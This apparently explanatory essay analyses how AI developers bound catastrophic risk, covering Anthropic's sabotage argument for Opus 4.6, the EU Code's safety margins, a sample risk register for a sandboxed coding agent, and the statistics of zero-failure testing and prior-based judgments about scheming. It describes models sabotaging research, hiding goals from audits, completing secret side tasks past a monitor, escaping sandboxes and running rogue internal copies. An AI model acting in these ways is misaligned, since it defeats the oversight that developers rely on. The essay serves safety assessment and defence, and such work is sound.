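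Harder testing helps only while the tests still distinguish between models. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated research tests that they no longer helped to rule out dangerous ability. On one set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's limit of 0.6 for ruling out the skill of an entry-level researcher. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that three months of better tooling could enable the model to replace such a researcher. The survey was imprecise, with estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranging from 30 to 700 percent. Anthropic admitted that its case for ruling out this level of ability was weaker than for any earlier model and that it didn't know how much margin remained.

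### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's argument about sabotage in the same report combines all four kinds of reasoning. The hazard is that a model uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with those systems or the organization's decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research results. Anthropic makes four claims about Opus 4.6.

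| Claim | Main evidence | Acknowledged weakness | Dependence on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Wide use of similar models without warning signs; training tasks too narrow to reward seeking power | A cautious model might behave well for months to avoid detection | Some: staff and outside researchers must see how people use the earlier models |
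| An audit found no such goals | Simulated scenarios, early use, outside testing and study of the model's internal workings | Untested situations might trigger bad behavior | Some: the tests must resemble real use |
| The model couldn't hide such goals from the audit | Careless errors; an 18 percent success rate at secret side tasks | Testers did not fine-tune the model to draw out this ability | Little: the claim is mostly about ability |
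| The model can't plan well enough in secret to defeat the safeguards | Weak results without visible reasoning; the staff survey | The gap between the model and a human researcher is hard to measure | Strong: the claim assumes that the safeguards are working |

The dangerous goals in the table are *coherent*, meaning that a model would pursue them across many situations while hiding them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a standalone version of the argument, notes that sabotage doesn't require such goals. Ruling them out simplifies the problem, because a model without them is very unlikely to be systematically resisting its developer's tests and safeguards. Anthropic considers its argument weaker for a model that turns harmful only in unusual situations, and it relies on safeguards to address much of that risk.

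The evidence that the audit would work is mixed. In one experiment, an automated audit caught seven of ten weaker models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, a form of sabotage relevant here. The 18 percent figure comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish a secret task while appearing to work only on another task, and a monitor reads its reasoning. A second test examined whether a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, but it drew out so little of the model's ability that Anthropic put no confidence in the results.

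To reach an overall rating, Anthropic considers eight paths to catastrophe. It judges how often the model would have to misbehave on each path and how difficult the hardest steps would be, then grades the factors that reduce the risk as weak, moderate or strong. Frequency matters because frequent misbehavior is easier to catch. One internal monitor reads at least 10 percent of most employees' prompts to Anthropic's coding tool. If it sampled 10 percent at random and recognized every harmful action it read, it would have a 10 percent chance of catching a single harmful action, but about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of 22. Other safeguards, such as human review of code before it enters a shared codebase, therefore have to deal with rare acts.

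The overall rating is "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic gives no rule for deriving it from the grades. The least protected path is a "rogue internal deployment", in which the model runs a copy of itself inside the company without the usual safeguards. Anthropic grades the model's lack of any tendency to do this as moderate protection and grades monitoring as weak, and it lists no other moderate or strong factor. Every other path has at least one strong factor or two moderate ones. A rogue deployment would also be difficult to carry out, so the rating may still be right. But without a rule, a reader couldn't tell whether the overall rating should change if monitoring on another path fell from moderate to weak.

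The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic trusts its audit because the model is bad at hiding things, and it trusts its monitoring partly for the same reason. A more capable successor could weaken both at once, so an analyst can't multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent.

Parts of the argument could fail even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic doesn't monitor outside customers' use for sabotage and relies on users and researchers to report problems, so a bound that holds inside the company may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic also assumes that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for the model to influence important decisions, but admits that it sees little of how governments use its models. It further assumes that people take part in all critical safety research. With people involved, it thinks a model that deliberately worked badly could make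 an experiment take up to four times as long, but probably no longer. It expects human involvement to provide less protection as it builds agents that do safety research automatically.

Anthropic sets a few measurable warning signs. A score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena would be a clear reason for concern, as would a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 did. Opus 4.6 failed 82 percent of the time with its reasoning monitored, so the second sign means a failure rate below 41 percent, or a success rate above 59 percent. The two thresholds are therefore nearly the same on this test, and both are far above the current score. However, Anthropic has no human results for comparison and no firm basis for saying what score would be dangerous.

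### What the EU Code asks developers to write down

Two parts of the Code (Samwald et al.) affect whether somebody can update a bound later. Measure 4.1 requires a *safety margin* when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment, and for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation. It must also allow for safeguards that people circumvent, switch off or subvert.

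The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no number, and developers may express the risk in words such as "moderate". It is hard to tell how much of a margin has been used up when it is stated only in words, so developers should tie it to a measurement where they can, as Anthropic did with SHADE-Arena. Under the Code, the margin should also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so developers can learn from past errors. For example, a developer that has seen a new scaffold double a test score should allow for another doubling.

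Measure 7.2 requires the developer to report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI has adopted nearly the same wording. This amounts to a list of validity conditions, but the measure doesn't require the developer to say how it would discover that one had failed, or who would act. Separate rules cover when to update the report. A developer could satisfy the measure by writing "the justification assumes effective monitoring" without giving anyone a reason to test the monitor.

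### A register for a coding agent

A register can supply the missing details. Suppose a software company lets a coding agent work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with a copy of the company's code but no access to live systems. An automated monitor watches for escapes and shuts down the agent when it sees one. The company wants to bound the risk that the agent gets out and damages the customer database, and its limit is 0.05 such events a year. With invented figures, the bound is

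$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.01 \text{ a year}$$

The first number is the number of tasks per year. The fractions are upper bounds on how often the agent tries to escape, how often an attempt succeeds, and how often the monitor misses a successful attempt. The company assumes that any escape the monitor misses will damage the database. Its register lists six conditions.

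| Condition | Evidence | Sign of failure | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does at most 50,000 tasks a year | 30,000 tasks last year | More than 4,000 tasks in a month | Engineering manager | Update the count and check that the monitor is keeping up |
| It tries to escape in at most 1 in 5,000 tasks | No attempts in 15,000 realistic test tasks | A third attempt within a year, or any attempt that the agent conceals | AI safety lead | Have a person approve each command, and recompute |
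| At most 1 in 50 attempts succeeds | No escapes in 150 tests in which staff told it to escape | Any escape, in tests or in use | Security lead | Stop the agent, repair the sandbox and recompute |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 20 escapes | It caught all 60 simulated escapes | A miss in the weekly test, or a session without a log | Head of security operations | Have a person watch every session until the monitor passes a new test |
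| The agent has only the access it had in testing | An engineer inspected the running system | A daily automated check finds extra access | Infrastructure lead | Remove the access, then assess what the agent did with it |
| The model is the tested version, or one similarly safe | The supplier's version number and benchmark scores | Notice of a new version, or an unexplained change in scores | Supplier manager | Keep the old version until the new one passes the tests |

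The test results support each of the three ceilings with 95 percent confidence, provided that the tests resemble real use. The bound allows ten escape attempts a year, but the company acts at the third because it expects far fewer than ten and an early warning gives it time to investigate. If testers had elicited the agent's abilities poorly and 1 in 10 attempts could succeed, the bound would rise to the limit of 0.05 and use up the margin.

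As with the clerk and the skilful forgery, the monitor's ceiling of 1 in 20 missed escapes has to hold for the escapes a capable agent would attempt. If the simulated escapes were all clumsy, the company has to assume that the monitor misses every escape, which raises the bound to 0.2, four times the limit. Anthropic's argument has the same weakness, because a model that can deceive the audit might also deceive the monitor.

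The register also shows how a failure or change in one row affects others. The monitor counts escape attempts, so if it stops working, the agent will appear to have stopped trying to escape. A new model version casts doubt on three other rows, because the company tested escape attempts, successful escapes and monitoring with the old version.

Now suppose an engineer gives the agent a database password to fix an urgent bug. The agent no longer needs to escape, so the ceiling of 1 in 50 becomes 1 and the bound rises to 0.5. If the monitor looks only for escapes, it won't notice a login with a valid password, and the bound rises to 10. The bound of 10 still assumes that the agent will misuse the password no more often than it tried to escape, which nobody has tested. The next daily check should find the new access, and the infrastructure lead can remove it without recalculating anything first.

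Anthropic's February report, like the one from 2025, lists circumstances that would put its main claims in doubt and suggests responses to a few of them. The list is a good start on a register, but it names no owners, so it is unclear who should notice if, say, a government began to rely heavily on Claude.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a more basic feature of AI safety arguments. They come from safety assurance, where engineers write *safety cases*, structured arguments supported by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers and developers have borrowed the term but, Feakins and colleagues argue, left out much of the practice behind it.

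Their main complaint is that the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, while an engineer's safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. In the AI version, as they describe it, a system counts as safe because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. They fear that this leads to "paper safety", in which the safety case serves only to approve a decision already made.

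They also find faults in how researchers construct the arguments. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Defining harm only as disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage also makes it unclear whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard before it can cause such a disaster.

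The best reply is that AI developers can't design out hazards the way engine makers can. Developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, so they have to discover many of them by testing. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that developers can't remove all knowledge about weapons from training data this large. They also expect many quantitative assurance methods to work poorly for AI. Their example of risk reduction relies on training the model with human feedback and then training it to reason about safety rules, which AI developers already do.

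The complaint about timing also applies less to recent practice than to the papers it was made about. Anthropic's February argument covers how the company trained Opus 4.6 and how it monitors the model in use, and the EU Code requires risk assessment throughout a model's life. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also reports that one AI safety case was consistent with established assurance methods in how it justified a claim of safety, though a single case is little evidence about the field.

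The reply is weaker on whether developers have done enough to reduce the risk. UK safety regulation requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A bound can't show this, because it only shows whether the risk is below a limit. Anthropic admits that it hadn't tested its automatic monitors end to end and had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably staff report bad behavior. Doing more on both looks practicable, so a safety engineer would ask why the company hadn't, even if the risk was already very low. The software company would face the same question if a second monitor were cheap, even though its bound of 0.01 is well below its limit.

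## Calculating a numerical bound and carrying it to a new environment

The register for the coding agent supported each of its ceilings with tests in which nothing went wrong. Such tests are often the only numerical evidence about a rare hazard, and a short calculation turns their results into a bound. The same calculation shows how far the bound still holds when people use the system more or for other purposes.

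### From clean tests to a bound

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant $n$ test tasks and sees no failure. If the assistant fails each task with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The analyst looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have been only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

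$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is $10^{-4}$, or one failure in 10,000 tasks, with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95 percent. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the analyst believed before the tests. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6 divided by the number of tests, instead of 3 divided by that number.

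Engineers often use this method to test protection systems, which shut a plant down in an emergency (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). The computer that protects the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. About 4,600 tests without a failure would have been enough for 99 percent confidence in that claim.

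Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that an international safety standard attaches to the method, and AI tests can easily violate two of them. One is that the tests must be independent. If the 30,000 tests are really 300 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the assistant handles either all the wordings of a scenario or none, the company has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1 in 100. An analyst who is unsure whether the tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives the lowest confidence an analyst can have in a bound, given partial beliefs about how test results are correlated.

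The other condition is that the tester notices every failure. If an automatic grader catches only half of them, a clean record limits the rate of *noticed* failures to $10^{-4}$ and the rate of all failures to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. If the tester does notice every failure, one failure in 30,000 tests raises the bound from $10^{-4}$ to about $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, provided the company leaves the assistant unchanged. If the company retrains the assistant to fix the problem, it has a new system and should start counting tests from zero, as nuclear engineers do when they correct a protection system's software.

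Combining several bounds lowers confidence in the result. The bound in the coding agent's register is the product of three ceilings, each with a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all three together, the company would need about 98.3 percent confidence in each. At that level, its annual bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.025, still below its limit of 0.05.

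### More use, and a different mix of use

Now the company releases the assistant and expects 100,000 tasks a year, so the bound on expected failures is 10 a year. If use grows tenfold, the bound per task stays at $10^{-4}$, because the assistant is no more likely to fail on any one task, but the bound on expected failures rises to 100 a year. The company would still meet a limit on failures per task but might exceed a limit on failures per year.

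A change in the mix of use is harder to handle. Suppose 90 percent of the tests were chats, in which the assistant only answers questions, and 10 percent were agent tasks, in which it acts through other software. In the new deployment, 50 percent are agent tasks. The company has seen no failures, so it can't tell which category is more dangerous. In the worst case, only agent tasks fail, and raising their share from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the overall failure rate by $0.5/0.1 = 5$. If the rate within each category stays the same, the new overall rate is at most five times the old one, so the bound becomes $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

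Bishop and Povyakalo derive the general rule. If category $i$ had $n_i$ clean tests and makes up a share $s_i$ of the new use, then with 95 percent confidence

$$\text{failure rate} \le 3 \times \max_i \left(\frac{s_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.5/3,000 for agent tasks and 0.5/27,000 for chats, so agent tasks set the bound. The formula doesn't add the categories because a clean record would have been far less than 5 percent likely if both had been at their individual ceilings. The bound is the same as if the company had run 6,000 tests in the new mix, 3,000 of each kind, so the remaining 24,000 chat tests don't lower it.

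Next the company adds a tool that it has never tested, and 1 percent of tasks use it. The formula would now divide by zero, so the only upper bound on the tool's failure rate is 1. If every task that uses the tool fails, those tasks contribute 0.01 to the overall failure rate. The other tasks add almost 0.0005, for a bound of about 0.0105.

| Situation | Bound per task | Tasks per year | Expected failures per year, at most |
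|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the tests | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Ten times the use | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Half agent tasks | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Half agent tasks, then 1 percent of use moves to an untested tool | 0.0105 | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| The same, after 60 clean tests of the tool | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 50 |

Nobody expects 1,050 failures, but the company has no evidence against them. Because the tool accounts for so little use, 60 clean tests are enough to improve the bound. The company could also argue that the tool can't cause the harm, for example because it can only read a public calendar. Reweighting the old tests can account for a shift among categories the company has already tested, but a new category needs new evidence or a new argument.

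*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) is less strict about untested categories in its treatment of changing use.

It gives a category a failure probability of $1/(2+t)$ after $t$ clean tests, so an untested category starts at one half. Using one half would put the tool's contribution at 0.005. But one half is the average of all possible failure rates, treated as equally likely, and the true rate could be higher.

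A bound can rise sharply when a rarely tested category becomes more common, even if no category is new. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system has passed 3,000 tests across five categories, but only six tests were in the rarest. If use matches the tests, the bound is 0.001. If the rarest category's share is ten percentage points higher than expected, the formula gives a bound of 0.051 and an exact calculation gives 0.040. With 300 extra tests of that category, the worst case would have been about 0.002. An older formula, which Ehrenberger published in 2013, gives 0.002 even without the extra tests, about a twentieth of the exact bound.

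*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes similar reweighting for AI systems whose existing test cases don't match the expected mix of use. The analyst compares each category's share of the tests with its expected share of use and weights the results accordingly. This works when some tests have failed. If none have, the reweighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights, and the paper's confidence interval has zero width, so the analyst has to reweight the bound instead.

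This calculation assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same, but the rate could be higher in the new environment. The agent tasks in the tests may have been short errands, while customers bring jobs that last for hours. Someone who wants to misuse the assistant will also choose the tasks on which it fails most often. Adding a tool may even change how the assistant behaves on tasks that never use it. In the simulated bank described earlier, models behaved differently once they had a transfer tool. If having the tool changes the assistant's behavior, the untested category is every task in which the tool is available, not just 1 percent of use.

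### How far past operation can support future use

A zero-failure bound gives little assurance about a long deployment. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, a ceiling of $10^{-4}$ per task lets the company promise a 95 percent chance of no failure for only about the next 500 tasks. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows that a company can claim much more if it had good reason to trust the system beforehand.

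The calculation begins with a *prior*, the probability an analyst assigns before seeing the new evidence. Here it is the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. Suppose it is 90 percent. The calculation assumes nothing about the failure rate in the other 10 percent of cases and uses whichever rate gives the highest risk of future failure. A very high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would add little future risk, so the worst rate lies in between.

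For a system that has completed 30,000 tasks and has 150,000 ahead of it, the worst-case failure rate is about 1 in 80,000 tasks. At that rate, the system would have had a 69 percent chance of completing the first 30,000 tasks without failure and would have an 84 percent chance of failing during the next 150,000. The clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10 to about 7 percent, so the chance of a future failure is at most about $0.07 \times 0.84$, or 6 percent. The company can therefore be 94 percent confident that the system will complete five times as many tasks as it has so far without failing.

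The result depends heavily on the prior. If the company gives the system only a 50 percent chance of being free of faults, Bishop and colleagues' method supports about 6,000 more tasks instead of 150,000. The horizon is also measured in tasks, so how long it lasts depends on the rate of use. At a steady rate, two clean months would support the next ten months. If use then rose tenfold, the company would reach the end of the horizon after one month.

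Few people would give a large language model a 90 percent chance of having no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider that assumption implausible for most self-driving software, which depends on machine learning, but reasonable for a simple safety monitor that brakes when it detects an obstacle. The invoice company could perhaps use the method for a fixed cap on payments, which a few lines of ordinary code can enforce, but not for the agent. A single mishap invalidates the argument, and so does any change to the system or its use, unless the company can show that the change doesn't reduce safety.

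*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts when the analyst is only fairly confident that a new environment is no worse. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter and now faces summer, when adverse conditions make up 9 percent of driving scenarios, down from 14 percent in winter. The analyst is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. For each season, the analyst is also 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The analyst wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

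After 200 clean summer scenarios, the analyst's confidence is at least 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 percent, roughly the same increase as another 120 clean summer scenarios would have given. More winter driving would add little, because the analyst is not certain that summer is no worse than winter, and that doubt limits how much winter results can raise the confidence.

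This is better than counting the old evidence in full or discarding it, but the exchange rate of about eight to one depends on the priors. The weather figures support the belief that summer is no worse, but they don't show that the analyst's confidence in it should be 90 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the car itself doesn't change, and leave software updates to later work. An AI developer could use the method when the same assistant moves from one group of customers to a less demanding one. It wouldn't suit an agent that has just gained a payment tool, because the developer would have no good reason to believe that the new situation is no worse.

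### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test in which the model doesn't fail counts the same whether or not the model came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring the probability that the query produces a bad answer, which it calls the query's *elicitation probability*. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million attempts. The paper estimates the elicitation probability either by sampling many answers or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

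A large deployment will contain queries more dangerous than those in a small test, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even if the company saw no harmful answers in its test of 1,000.

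The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method also predicted how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions, though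 only in multiple-choice questions.

These forecasts are estimates, not bounds. The forecast of the worst query was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method, but a 95 percent bound should be too low at most 5 percent of the time. An analyst would have to add a margin to turn the forecast into a bound, and Jones and colleagues don't provide the uncertainty range needed to calculate that margin.

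They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The method therefore helps when the number of queries rises, but not when the mix of queries changes. The people sending queries in these experiments also did not adapt to the model's refusals.

Later work doesn't remove this limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst query in a simulated deployment. But it randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions between the test and the deployment, so almost every deployment question had a near-copy in the test.

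*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates rare probabilities in stages. The method starts with a random set of prompts, keeps those that produce the worst responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final set crosses the threshold for severe behavior, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses.

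The method needs a behavior that varies by degree, such as length, so that partial progress can guide the search. It also draws its prompts from an artificial distribution, and the results varied substantially when the researchers changed that distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. A company could use these probabilities to compare two models, but not as the value of $p$ in a bound for its own customers.

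### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Every calculation so far gives the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for a very small risk, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the calculated figure. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

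$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an analyst has bounded a risk at $10^{-6}$, there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is $10^{-3}$ if it is. The total is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 10^{-3} \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

This total is 11 times the stated bound, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Running ten times as many tests might reduce the stated bound to $10^{-7}$, but the total would still be about $10^{-5}$.

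A 1 percent chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps to reach an annual risk below $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument, far more than the calculated risk.

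The safety argument for that collider was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below $10^{-12}$ a year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

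Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. For the AI assistant, the theory might be that behavior in tests predicts behavior in use, and the model might be the division of tasks into chats and agent tasks. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal a mistake in either.

The invoice company can apply the same formula. Its bound is 0.01 large losses a year if the clerk checks every payment, and 10 if nobody does. With a 1 percent chance that the clerk has quietly stopped checking, the total is about 0.11, more than twice the limit of 0.05. The company can lower this total much more cheaply by confirming that the clerk is still checking than by running more tests on the agent.

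A second, independent argument also helps. In the example with a bound of $10^{-6}$, suppose another argument supports the same bound and has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 0.1 percent, and the total falls to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, and Anthropic's audit and monitoring are not independent of each other.

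Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than calculated, because when the calculated risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A serious difficulty is that analysts usually have to guess the risk if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that they had little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. The formula still shows which guesses a decision depends on. If the limit in the example were $10^{-5}$, the analyst could not meet it by improving the original calculation, and would have to defend either a lower chance of error or a lower risk if the argument is wrong.

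### Updating a judgment that rests on priors

Some important probabilities don't come from counting anything. One is the chance that a model is scheming. An analyst can begin with a prior and update it with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the model were scheming with how probable it would be otherwise:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{scheming})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not scheming})}$$

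Suppose the prior probability that a model is scheming is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The model passes an audit that a scheming model would pass 30 percent of the time and an honest model 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8 percent.

The same calculation shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 0.25 percent and the analyst pessimistically assumes that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe.

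| Prior probability of scheming | Strength of evidence needed to reach 0.25 percent |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 to 1 |
| 3 percent | 12 to 1 |
| 1 percent | 4 to 1 |

The audit in the example provides evidence of only 3 to 1. Even with a prior of 3 percent, an audit that every honest model passes would have to catch 11 out of 12 scheming models to lower the probability of scheming to about 0.25 percent, and the scheming models would all be trying to pass. The analyst could instead argue that safeguards would stop 11 out of 12 scheming models from causing a catastrophe, which also reduces 3 percent to 0.25 percent.

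Running more audits doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence. Three independent audits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, would together provide 27 to 1, but if a model that can fool one can fool all of them, the total is still only 3 to 1. A ratio may also change with the environment. Passing a chat-only audit is weaker evidence about a model that now controls a bank account, because a scheming model might have had no reason to misbehave in a chat. The analyst therefore has to reconsider the ratio after such a change.

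One objection is that these numbers are too subjective to support a decision. Suppose two experts agree that the evidence lowers the odds by a factor of 10, but one starts from a prior of 20 percent and the other from 1 percent. They end at about 2.4 percent and 0.1 percent. The calculation looks precise, but they fall on opposite sides of the limit only because their priors differed.

The objection is right that such a calculation can't settle a close case, and nobody should use it to claim that a risk is 0.2 percent rather than 0.3. But an expert who rates the risk "very low" without giving numbers also relies on a prior, and the reader can't see what it was. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgment to remain important in arguments about software reliability, because much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the two experts write down their numbers,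 a reader can at least see that they disagree about the prior and not about the audit, so another audit of the same kind is unlikely to make them agree.

An analyst who needs a bound can then use the highest prior a reasonable expert would defend and check whether the evidence is strong enough even for that expert. The analyst should choose the prior and the ratios before seeing the test results, because a company that chooses them afterwards can make almost any model pass.

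## Whether deployment data can keep a bound current

An AI assistant that passed 30,000 tests before release may complete more tasks than that in its first few months of use. If analysts could add those results to the bound as they arrived, they could keep it current without redoing the argument behind it. This is possible for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognize, but much harder for the rare and severe failures that most bounds cover.

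### Why repeated checks weaken an ordinary bound

An ordinary 95 percent bound has at most a 5 percent chance of being too low if the analyst calculates it once, after a preset number of tasks. A company that recalculates it after every batch gets many chances to see a low value by luck. If the company acts on the first value it likes, the chance that this value is too low is higher than 5 percent.

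Suppose the company will let its assistant work unsupervised as soon as the bound on its failure rate falls below 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, so any bound below that is wrong. If the assistant never fails, the bound falls below 1 in 1,000 after about 3,000 tasks, and each failure delays this. If the company checks the bound after every task, it is more than twice as likely to make a wrong decision within 8,000 tasks as it would be if it checked only once.

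| Tasks completed | Most failures with which the bound passes | Chance that the company has wrongly ended supervision by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5.0 percent |
| 4,740 | 1 | 7.6 percent |
| 6,300 | 2 | 9.4 percent |
| 7,750 | 3 | 10.8 percent |

The chance of a wrong decision keeps rising as long as the company keeps checking, and in the long run one is certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show the same effect in a simulation. A standard bound with a nominal error rate of 10 percent kept to that rate when they checked it once, but quickly exceeded it when they rechecked it as data came in.

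### Bounds that stay valid at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each look at the data, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them are correct. The company can then check the data as often as it likes and act at any time.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5 percent chance of error among the looks at the data. In a version that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, the first look gets about 61 percent of the total, the second gets a quarter of the first look's share, the third gets a ninth of it, and so on indefinitely. With no failures in $n$ tasks, the ordinary bound is about $3/n$, while the divided version gives about $3.5/n$ at the first look and $8.5/n$ at the twelfth. A company that checks monthly therefore ends the year with a bound almost three times as wide as the ordinary one for the same number of tasks.

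A construction based on betting is usually cheaper. Imagine a gambler who bets that the failure rate is below some value $\alpha$. She starts with a wealth of 1, and after each task her wealth changes to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} \times \big(1 + \kappa(\alpha - r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the size of the analyst's stake. If the true rate is $\alpha$ or higher, she can't expect her wealth to grow, and Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. If it does reach 20, she can rule out a rate of $\alpha$ or higher with 95 percent confidence, however many times anyone has checked the results.

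*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses bets of this form with a stake of at most 0.5. At a constant stake of 0.5, every clean task multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1 + \alpha/2$, so her wealth reaches 20 when $n\alpha/2$ is about 3. The bound is therefore about $6/n$, and each failure adds roughly $1.4/n$. For the assistant with 30,000 clean tasks, the bound is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. To be able to look at any time, the company needs twice as many clean tasks for the same bound. A stake of 1 would restore the bound of $3/n$, but the gambler would lose almost all of her wealth at the first failure.

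If the failure rate changes over time, the bound with a constant stake still holds for the average rate so far, but not for today's rate, which may be much higher.

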